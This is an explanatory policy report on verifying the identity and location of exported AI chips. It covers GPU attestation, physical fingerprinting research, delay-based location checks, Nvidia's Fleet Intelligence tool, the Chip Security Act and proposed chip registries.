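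Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to issue a fix. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. The attack exploits how the processors encrypt memory, which a software update cannot easily change.

Sources disagree about how much physical access these products are meant to withstand. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may have physical access to the machine and can intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU. It excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging. Flashbots says commercial products explicitly exclude attackers with physical access. The vendors' replies to TEE.fail are closer to Flashbots' description.

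This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider with guards and cameras. It is much less reasonable for export control, where the suspected party may own the building and employ the guards. A regulator who relies on processor attestation from such an owner would also need seals, inspections or other evidence that nobody has tampered with the server.

The GPU's key is probably harder to reach. The GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, so an attacker can't unplug a memory module and connect it to a measuring device. According to Gu and colleagues, opening the package would be technically difficult and would probably destroy the silicon. A smuggler might still find the attempt worthwhile, because one stolen key could let any number of computers impersonate that GPU. However, they would all present the same certificate, so a verifier that saw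 their reports together could notice the copies, and Nvidia could revoke the certificate.

### When genuine chips fail

Attestation can also fail on an honest owner's chip. Nvidia issued an advisory about one such case, involving memory repairs on some Hopper GPUs. If diagnostics find a faulty memory channel, Nvidia's repair mechanism can permanently switch it off by programming fuses on the chip. The GPU then continues to work normally, and the owner does not have to return it.

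The repair also changes the measurements that the GPU reports. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation failed with a measurement mismatch error. Nvidia listed five affected driver versions, told users to upgrade, and stressed that the failures did not indicate a security problem.

An auditor can reduce false alarms of this kind by reading the individual claims as well as the overall result. The token has separate claims for the certificate chain, the signature, the nonce and the measurements. If only the measurements fail, the auditor still knows which chip responded and only has to determine whether its firmware and settings are acceptable. A dishonest owner could blame a memory repair for an unrelated mismatch, so the auditor should ask the owner to upgrade the driver and repeat the test.

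Attestation can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists unsupported driver and firmware versions, damaged or missing reference measurements, and expired certificates. In Intel's sample token, the GPUs' certificate chains expire in 9999, but the certificates for the reference measurements expire in late 2027. A GPU could therefore fail attestation in 2028 because someone used an old reference file, even though the GPU's own certificates were still valid.

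The check can also fail if Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable. Intel's service then returns an error instead of a token, and the nonce may expire before the user can finish. Intel recommends that customers program their software to retry. One version of Intel's client also stops with an error if any GPU in the machine is an unsupported type, so one old card can prevent it from attesting seven new ones.

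A regulator who required daily attestation would need rules for all these cases. If 0.5% of checks failed for innocent reasons, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would report about 50 failures a day. The regulator could ignore a GPU that passed the next day and investigate one that kept failing for a week. But under that rule, an owner who removed a GPU would have up to a week before the regulator investigated.

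### The keys in a GB200 rack

In newer systems, many parts besides the GPUs have their own identity keys. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the parts that have keys in a GB200 rack's switch trays, which connect the GPUs to one another. Most of these parts rely on an external root of trust, a small security chip that stores the key and measures the firmware of the part beside it. The table also includes the GPUs and types of network device that Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists as supporting attestation.

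| Part | Where the key is | What the key signs measurements of |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPU | Inside the GPU | GPU firmware and settings |
| Switch tray's management controller | External root of trust | The controller's firmware |
| Switch tray's FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) | External root of trust | The design loaded onto the chip |
| Switch tray's main processor | External root of trust | Start-up firmware |
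| Each of the tray's two NVSwitch chips | External root of trust | Switch firmware |
| Switch tray's TPM | TPM | Programs that start the operating system, and some firmware settings |
| Network devices such as ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3, where fitted | In the device or a chip beside it | The device's firmware |

Each switch tray therefore has six identity keys. The NVL72, the largest GB200 rack, has 72 GPUs and nine switch trays, which makes 126 keys before counting the network devices and any other parts of the compute trays.

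The TPM has two keys. One, the endorsement key, is certified by the TPM's manufacturer. It can only decrypt, and is used to prove possession of the TPM. The other, the initial attestation key, signs the measurements. Nvidia certifies this key and installs it before delivery (Nvidia, 2026). An auditor who has recorded only the endorsement key from an inventory would need to link it to the attestation key before checking a signature from the tray.

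All the external roots of trust have certificates that lead back to Nvidia, and Nvidia does not support certificates from anyone else. This makes checking simpler, because one root certificate covers all of them. But a government that did not want to rely on Nvidia could not substitute its own certificates.

An outside auditor does not usually contact these parts directly. The management controller collects their signed measurements, and the auditor needs a login from the operator to retrieve them. The auditor should supply the nonce. One of Nvidia's interfaces makes it optional, and the controller generates one if the user leaves it out. In that case the auditor cannot tell whether the measurements are new or the operator saved them earlier.

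These keys could help an auditor notice changes to a rack. If the auditor records them at installation and later gets no response from 18 of the rack's 72 GPUs, those 18 may have been removed. But a full set of valid signatures does not prove that the parts are still in one rack, because each signature identifies only one part and an operator could forward some of the challenges to trays elsewhere. Version 3.0 of Nvidia's GPU token has an optional claim about the connections between a GPU and its NVSwitch chips, which might reveal that the parts have been separated if the operator includes it.

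## Recognising a chip by its physical differences

A physical fingerprint is a measured pattern of manufacturing differences, such as small differences in speed between parts of a chip, that an auditor can use to recognise the chip later. It does not need a secret key, so it could still identify a chip whose key an owner had extracted.

### Why two chips of one model differ

No factory can make billions of transistors exactly alike. According to *ClusterBench* (2026), this process variation changes how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. Manufacturers also test chips and sort them by quality, and they often switch off a few units so they can sell chips with small defects. Two chips of the same model may therefore have different units switched off.

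The differences are large enough to affect ordinary work. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), which covers more than 90% of the GPUs at five large computing centres, found that performance varied by 8% on average, and by up to 22%, among GPUs of the same model in the same cluster. The differences also last, according to *PAL* (2024), a paper on scheduling work in GPU clusters. It reports that slow GPUs stay slow at all times of day and that temperature explains only part of the variation.

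Overall speed makes a poor fingerprint, because thousands of GPUs could all be 3% slower than average. Researchers instead measure many parts of the chip and look at the pattern. Nvidia GPUs do their calculations in units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and an H200 has 132 of them. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) compared two L40s, another data-centre model, by timing how long each SM took to fetch data from the cache, a fast memory on the chip.

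The two chips' average times were 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, too close to tell them apart. But times for the same SM typically differed by around 12 cycles between the chips, while repeated measurements of one SM varied by less than 0.01. A program that compared the patterns identified the right chip every time. Alpay and Başaran think the likely causes are process variation and the switched-off units, since each L40 uses 142 of the 144 SMs in its design. With only two chips, they could not estimate how often two L40s would look alike.

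### Enrolling a chip and comparing it later

In the first step, enrolment, someone the auditor trusts runs a measuring program on the chip, preferably before it is sold, and saves the results with the chip's UUID. Later the auditor has the chip run the same program and calculates how far the new results are from the saved ones.

Two measurements of the same chip never agree exactly, so the auditor has to choose how closely they must match. A stricter cut-off rejects more genuine chips but mistakes fewer other chips for them. Checking a cryptographic signature avoids this trade-off because the signature is either valid or not.

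In an influential early study of web privacy, *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) tested whether a website could track visitors by their GPUs. Their script timed the GPU as it drew a set of points, some of which needed a slow calculation. By changing which points were slow, the script could compare different units within the GPU. Among ten PCs with the same model of graphics card, the Nvidia GTX 1650, the method identified the right PC 95.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In another test, the researchers swapped two computers' processors, which had built-in GPUs, and the timing fingerprints moved with the processors.

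The method was much less accurate outside the laboratory. Given one earlier set of measurements from each of the volunteers' devices, it chose the right device 5.44% of the time, compared with 0.05% for guessing. The fingerprint therefore still helped trackers who combined it with other information, but an auditor could not rely on it alone. In one laboratory test, accuracy dropped to 50.3% after the computers restarted, and in another it fell from about 90% to 60% between two major versions of the Chrome browser. An auditor would need a fingerprint that survives years of restarts and software updates. However, an auditor could run a program directly on the GPU, while a website has to work through the browser.

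### A race between threads

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) designed a fingerprint for checking where AI chips are. A GPU runs many separate sequences of instructions, called threads, in parallel. Threads on different streaming multiprocessors (SMs) race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The first thread to arrive reads 0, the next reads 1, and so on, so the numbers show the order of arrival, which differs from one GPU to another. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results from all the SMs into one fingerprint.

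Tee and Happel add a seed to prevent an owner from replaying a saved fingerprint. The seed is a number that the auditor chooses for each challenge, much like the nonce in attestation. It determines which thread on each SM takes part and how long that thread waits before accessing the counter. In a test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

The main test used 24 H200s rented through the cloud marketplace Vast.ai. The program ran ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Eight of each set of ten runs served as enrolment, and the other two stood in for later checks. Each check found the closest enrolled fingerprint with the same seed and tested whether it came from the same GPU.

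A single run of the program identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Some runs were unusually noisy, so Tee and Happel also ran the program twice and used whichever run matched better. That raised the accuracy to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The intervals are about as wide as 480 and 240 independent trials would give, but all the runs came from the same 24 chips. The intervals therefore indicate how reliably the method recognises those chips in another run, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform with 25,000 H200s.

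Tee and Happel call their function a proof of concept and want tests on more GPUs and seeds. They have not established that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip has been shipped, switched off and on, or run at a different temperature. They also do not know whether an attacker could simulate a GPU well enough to produce the right answer without the chip. Because Nvidia keeps the details of its chips secret, Tee and Happel improved the function by trial and error. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting functions and holding some back, so that an owner cannot prepare for all of them.

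Enrolment could also take a long time, because the auditor should use each seed only once and needs saved results for every seed. One challenge a day for five years would require 1,825 seeds. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so eight runs per seed would take almost 12 hours for each chip. The auditor would also have to keep the results secret, because anyone with a copy could answer the challenges without the chip. A device identity key avoids both problems, since one public key can check any number of challenges and doesn't need to be secret.

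### False matches in a large registry

Suppose police seize an H200 and, because they do not trust the UUID it reports, compare its fingerprint with those of all *N* chips in a registry. If each wrong chip has a probability *p* of matching, they should expect about *N* × *p* false matches. With a million chips and a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, they would get about 100 false matches along with the right one.

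Tee and Happel do not give a false-match rate, because their test picked the closest fingerprint and had no cut-off. Their 24 GPUs form 276 pairs. Even if no pair had produced a false match, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the false-match rate *p* is below about 1.1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs). At a rate of 1.1%, a search of a million chips would return about 11,000 false matches.

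To expect fewer than one false match, the police would need *p*, the chance that two different chips falsely match, to be below one in a million. To show that it is, they would have to test about 2,450 chips, which form about 3 million pairs, and find no false matches. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the pairs as independent, although each chip belongs to many of them.

Identifying devices in larger pools has been difficult in practice. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) introduced the counter method that Tee and Happel improved. Run through a browser, the original method identified the right device 70% of the time from a pool of 500.

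Checking one claimed identity is easier. If the neocloud claims that a GPU in server N17 is the one ending in b70c, the auditor only has to compare that GPU's fingerprint with those saved for b70c. At a false-match rate of 1%, a randomly chosen substitute would have a 1 in 100 chance of passing. A second seed would reduce this to 1 in 10,000 if chips that look alike with the first seed are no more likely than other chips to look alike with the second.

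However, a dishonest owner would choose the substitute deliberately. Before moving b70c, the neocloud could measure 1,000 other H200s and leave the most similar one in its place. At a false-match rate of 1%, about ten of the 1,000 would pass a given challenge.

### The distance that a slow fingerprint can hide

Tee and Happel want the auditor to time the reply as well as check the fingerprint. The auditor subtracts the program's normal running time from the total response time, and the remainder limits how far away the chip can be. Each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 km of distance, as the next section explains.

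It is difficult to detect from response time that a chip has been moved when the program runs for 2.9 seconds. If the auditor can predict the running time only to within 1%, the uncertainty is about 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of roughly 2,900 km. An owner could move a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, without causing a suspicious delay. To reduce the uncertainty to 100 km, the auditor would have to predict the running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%.

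Tee and Happel warn that an owner could also create slack deliberately, by finding a more efficient way to run the program or by overclocking the GPU (running it above its normal speed). The farthest point on Earth is about 20,000 km away, which adds about 200 milliseconds of signal delay, so making the program 7% faster would hide a move to anywhere in the world. The auditor might also need to record a normal running time for each chip, since GPUs of the same model can differ by that much in ordinary work.

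A faster fingerprint would reduce the problem in proportion. An early prototype by Laor and colleagues, which also used a race between threads, took 150 milliseconds and was 98% accurate. At that speed, 1% of slack would hide about 150 km. But they tested it on ten older PCs with Intel GPUs, not on data-centre chips.

### Latency maps

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a different kind of fingerprint for tenants whose rented GPUs do not offer attestation. The tenant's program uses one SM at a time and measures how long it takes to fetch data from different regions of memory. The program records these delays in a latency map, a table with a row for each SM and a column for each region.

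To test the map's stability, researchers kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, at close to full load for six hours and made about one map a minute. The delay for a typical SM varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. Every map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that heavy work barely changes the map, though six hours is short compared with the years a chip spends in a data centre.

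The auditor may still need to enrol the chip under conditions similar to those of the later check. When Alpay and Başaran trained a program to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40, it was right only 8.5% of the time when the chip was under load. Training it on measurements taken under load raised this to 91.4%. The load had hardly changed the average delay for each SM, but it had changed the finer details of the delays.

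Alpay and Alpay also report distinguishing two physical chips with 100% accuracy. The chips were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, different products with 170 and 188 SMs, so a program could have distinguished them by counting SMs. The experiment therefore did not show that latency maps can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and refer readers to earlier research. The two L40s provide some direct evidence that latency maps can do this.

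The maps are more convincing for checking a chip's model. On an older V100, all the SMs share one undivided cache. On an H200, the map shows two groups of 66 SMs, and reaching the other group's part of the cache takes 31 extra cycles. A B200 has two pieces of silicon in one package, and its map shows two groups of 74 SMs, with 30 extra cycles of delay between the two pieces. A tenant paying for a B200 could tell from the map that the provider had supplied an H200.

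Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose another test of what hardware is present. An auditor sends the GPU large matrix multiplications and times its answers. A CPU or a small GPU would struggle to answer quickly enough. Neither this test nor the pattern that a GPU model shows in a latency map would reveal that an owner had replaced one H200 with another.

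To check the servers' locations, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices with published positions. They received timings to the B200's server from 169 devices and discarded one physically impossible timing. With the other 168, they placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. With timings from 167 devices, they placed the V100's server within 270 km of its claimed site, where the nearest usable device was farther away.

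An earlier attempt was less precise because it timed signals from the rented machine to 30 distant landmarks. The machine was supposed to be in Sofia, but the timings could not rule out Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay because a decoy computer could not reproduce the real GPU's map. However, the timed replies came from the server's network connection, not from the GPU, so a decoy at the claimed address could answer the timing requests itself and forward the mapping program to a GPU in another country. An administrator might also be able to replay an old map, because a good map looks the same every time. Tee and Happel's method avoids these weaknesses by making the GPU's answer to a new seed part of the timed reply, which is also why the 2.9-second running time matters so much.

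## Tying a chip's identity to a place

Location verification usually relies on how long a chip takes to reply to landmark servers, whose locations are known. GPS is less reliable because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an owner could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Timing is harder to fake because a reply cannot arrive before a signal has had time to reach the chip and return.

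### From a delay to a distance

A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Let *T* be the total time, *p* the time the chip takes to sign, and *v* the speed of the signal. The chip's distance from the landmark, *d*, then has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most about 100 km.

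Suppose the neocloud claims that its eight-GPU server is in Kuala Lumpur, and that a GPU takes 2 milliseconds to sign. Three landmarks get these invented results:

| Landmark | Total time | Travel time | Farthest the chip can be | A place this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 9 ms | 7 ms | 700 km | Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away |
| Penang, Malaysia | 7 ms | 5 ms | 500 km | Singapore, about 600 km away |
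| Kuala Lumpur | 3 ms | 1 ms | 100 km | Medan, Indonesia, about 340 km away |

The Singapore result alone shows that the chip is not in China, because a reply from Shenzhen would have taken at least 28 milliseconds. It does not show which country the chip is in. Adding the Penang result narrows the area to the overlap of two circles, which still includes Medan. The third landmark is close enough to the claimed site to exclude Medan.

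Cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delays, and an owner can deliberately hold back a reply. These can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one may come from a distant chip or a busy network. The auditor can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

The auditor still has to choose *v* and *p* carefully. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious auditor would allow 150 km for each millisecond of travel time. The Singapore limit would grow to 1,050 km, which still excludes Shenzhen. If the chip can sign faster than the auditor assumes, it could be farther away than the calculated limit, as with a slow fingerprint. Subtracting nothing for signing avoids this risk and gives 900 km from Singapore at fibre speed. But this limit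 is only useful if signing is quick. If signing took a full second, the limit would be 100,000 km, more than twice the Earth's circumference.

The measurement is also of little use unless the right chip answered. In the relay described earlier, a cheap computer at the registered address forwards challenges to server N17 abroad. If the computer is in Kuala Lumpur and N17 is in Shenzhen, forwarding adds about 25 milliseconds, which the auditor will notice if the signature is part of the timed reply. Otherwise, the computer could answer the timing request itself. An owner who had extracted the chip's key could also sign from anywhere.

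Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that the method would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used servers from Google's cloud, so an operator might not need to build new ones. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the price of the chips, since the smuggling case against Hsu alone involved at least $160 million worth.

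### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler has no reason to let a GPU reply to a landmark, so a diverted chip would usually fail to reply rather than reply from the wrong country. Chips with honest owners also fail to reply when they are in storage, under repair or at a site with no internet connection.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that customers often kept servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up (Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026)). Nvidia had investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, but Megaspeed blocked some of those efforts. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was trying to keep some of the boxes from being inspected.

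About a month earlier, Huang had said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An accurate count of GPUs in working servers could still omit any in unopened boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The US Justice Department is investigating.

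A landmark cannot detect a GPU that is still in its box, so a regulator would need a deadline, such as one reply every 30 days, and inspectors to visit the owners of chips that miss it. If 2% of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs were offline at any given time, the owner would have about 200 to explain. A longer deadline would reduce false alarms but give a smuggler more time to move the chips. The first deadline would also have to be counted from delivery, because otherwise a GPU that nobody installed would never miss it.

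The regulator also needs a list of the chips that should be replying to notice that one is missing. IAPS therefore recommended combining timing with a central chip registry.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. A small program on each server, called an agent, collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent records the GPUs' power use, temperature, clock speed, activity, memory use and errors, according to Nvidia (2026). It also monitors the server's processor, disks, network and driver software.

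Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so operators can check what it collects. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings. Operators can use the data to find overheating GPUs, idle machines and failing parts.

When the agent enrols a server, it reads the system UUID, according to the version 1.6 release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. An administrator can rewrite this firmware UUID, and some cheap motherboards share the same one. It helps keep one server's measurements together, but it is weak evidence that the server is genuine. The agent also does not enrol machines without suitable GPUs. This prevents honest mistakes, but the owner controls the machine and could run an altered copy of the agent.

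Attestation provides much stronger evidence, but Nvidia supports it only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. On those GPUs, the agent collects signed measurements every day or whenever the operator asks, and Nvidia's remote service checks them. The neocloud's eight H200s belong to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence can collect their temperatures but cannot verify their identity. The H100s and H200s in the Hsu smuggling case would have the same limitation.

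The service also creates inventory reports for auditors. Since version 1.5, a user can request the report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate. The signature protects the report against later editing, but the agent's data may still be inaccurate. The inventory also shows when each machine's agent last checked in (listed as "last seen"), which could help an auditor find servers that have stopped reporting.

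Nvidia has published less about how the tool determines location. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia's later release post and release notes do not describe this measurement. They describe "compute zones", which are groups of servers at the same physical or cloud location. Users could create and rename these zones until version 1.4.1, when the agent began assigning them automatically.

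So a customer can no longer simply type a false zone name into Nvidia's portal. But Nvidia does not explain how the agent chooses a zone, and if the agent reads the name from a settings file, the owner can still choose it. It is also unclear from the notes whether any timed reply includes a GPU's signature, which would be necessary to expose a relay.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and presented it as a way to keep GPUs running well (Nvidia). The general release followed on 11 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia offered it free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants.

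The first reported requirement came in early November and applied to Southeast Asia, which US authorities consider a major smuggling route. Cloud companies there had to enrol their chips to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. By default, the tool still did not require users to share locations with Nvidia or the US government. A spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted data would contact the users directly.

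On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States generally and linked it to BIS audits. The company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will check locations during audits.

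Nvidia's most obvious sanction would be to stop supplying a company that refuses. This could work well against a neocloud that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but it would have little effect on a shell company that buys one shipment and disappears.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that Nvidia has not published the total number subject to the requirement, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share it covers. The figure also does not show how many of these GPUs are outside the United States or support attestation. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

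### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia can change its own requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025, would legally require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips going abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

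Commerce could therefore choose among very different methods. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. A legal attestation here is a company's formal statement, not a signature from a chip. The budget office expects BIS to need ten more employees because of the bill, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

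A marked-up draft from the House Rules Committee shows how the bill became more flexible. The drafters required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms instead of "outfitted with" them, which more easily covers an audit or another measure outside the chip. They also extended a deadline from 180 days to one year. The draft would also require licence holders to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its authorised location.

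This flexibility makes the bill easier to comply with but could also make it much weaker. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly gave false information about who would use the servers and then showed inspectors dummy servers. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for a visit. But of these methods, only audits can check chips in boxes or at sites without an internet connection.

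*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that having chips send a location signal was the cheapest of the methods it compared, according to Infobae (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considered this method the hardest to evade. If both judgements are right, the US Commerce Department would have little reason to rely on company statements alone for chips that are online.

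The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version included it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House had passed a version without comparable measures, so negotiators had to agree on whether to keep the measures (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

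On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). People familiar with the talks said the bill had changed little. It would direct Commerce to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The negotiators had not yet published the final text, and Congress still had to pass it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

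At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China and attributed this to "our customers' customers' customer". He also told the senators that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had promoted the same software mainly as a way to save power and find faulty parts.

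### Objections from industry and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, disputes this. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

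Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. A stronger objection is that the tool is untested, since Nvidia has published no trial in which an owner tried to deceive it. The bill requires only what is feasible, so Commerce could exempt chips that cannot support a particular method.

Another objection is that the bill could create new security weaknesses in the chips and in the systems that use them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That arrangement addresses the fear of government surveillance better than the fear of hackers,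 because any program that runs on thousands of servers and reports to a central service is a possible target, even if it can only read data.

The Townhall opinion piece, by a former congressman, predicts that location checks would lead buyers to avoid American chips. In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This growth is weak evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would react to a location check, because it came before any tracking law existed and Chinese companies already could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

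China objects that a tracking feature could be a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Its top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about this, and Nvidia firmly denied it, according to TRT World. When the company announced its monitoring software, it said its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" (Nvidia). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.

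Timing a signed reply does not need either feature. The chip only has to answer a challenge, and a customer who installed the agent voluntarily can remove it. A legal requirement would take away some of that choice, but the Chip Security Act would only help authorities find diverted chips, not turn them off. Foster plans to go further next year by proposing that operating an advanced chip require a licence. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Infobae describes the plan only briefly, but a chip that stopped working without a valid licence would be much closer to what the Chinese regulator fears.

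### The same building, a different user

A chip can still pass every location check after its user changes. If a Chinese AI company rents the neocloud's server over the internet after customer B leaves, the GPUs in Kuala Lumpur will respond to the landmarks as quickly as before.

This is a large gap if the aim is to limit China's access to computing power. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies rent two-fifths of their AI compute overseas. At the December hearing, Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could all be at the locations listed in their export papers.

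Nvidia has also asked its buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies, according to Infobae. No location check can show whether a buyer is complying, so Nvidia would need to see the buyer's customer records.

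## Chip registries and counting compute across providers

A chip registry lists chips by identifier, along with details such as each chip's owner, site and status. A regulator could use one to see which chips have failed to respond to a location check, or to find the last known owner of a chip that police have seized. It can also help the regulator add up the compute that several providers report.

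### What an entry holds and what changes it

An entry for one of the neocloud's H200s might contain its UUID and board serial number, the model, the owner's legal name, the data centre's address, and a status such as "in use", "under repair" or "destroyed". Like a provider's inventory, the entry should date every change, and it should also name whoever reported the change.

Two proposals give detailed rules for keeping registry entries up to date. *OHGOOD*, an article on the forum LessWrong, proposes an international non-profit to keep a register of AI chips and their owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to ban the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the treaty, states would register their larger clusters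 with an international technical body.

| Event | Non-profit's register | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Maker sends the chip's identifier and details | Technical body monitors the factories |
| Sale | Buyer confirms it, for example within 7 days | State gives 14 days' notice, and the technical body must approve |
| Move to another site | Site is a possible later addition to the register | Same notice and approval as for a sale |
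| Rental | Provider records it on the renter's account, for example within 7 days | No separate rule in the article on registers |
| Breakage or scrapping | Status changes; large numbers may lead to an investigation | Chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction |

The stricter rules would make repairs more work. The neocloud removed the faulty GPU ending in 4e21 from server N17 in February. Under the draft treaty, that GPU would stay on the register as a working chip, and the neocloud could not send it to a repair centre without giving two weeks' notice and getting approval. A provider that replaces two GPUs a week would need about 100 approvals a year if it sent each one separately. The benefit is that an owner could no longer explain a missing chip by claiming to have thrown it away.

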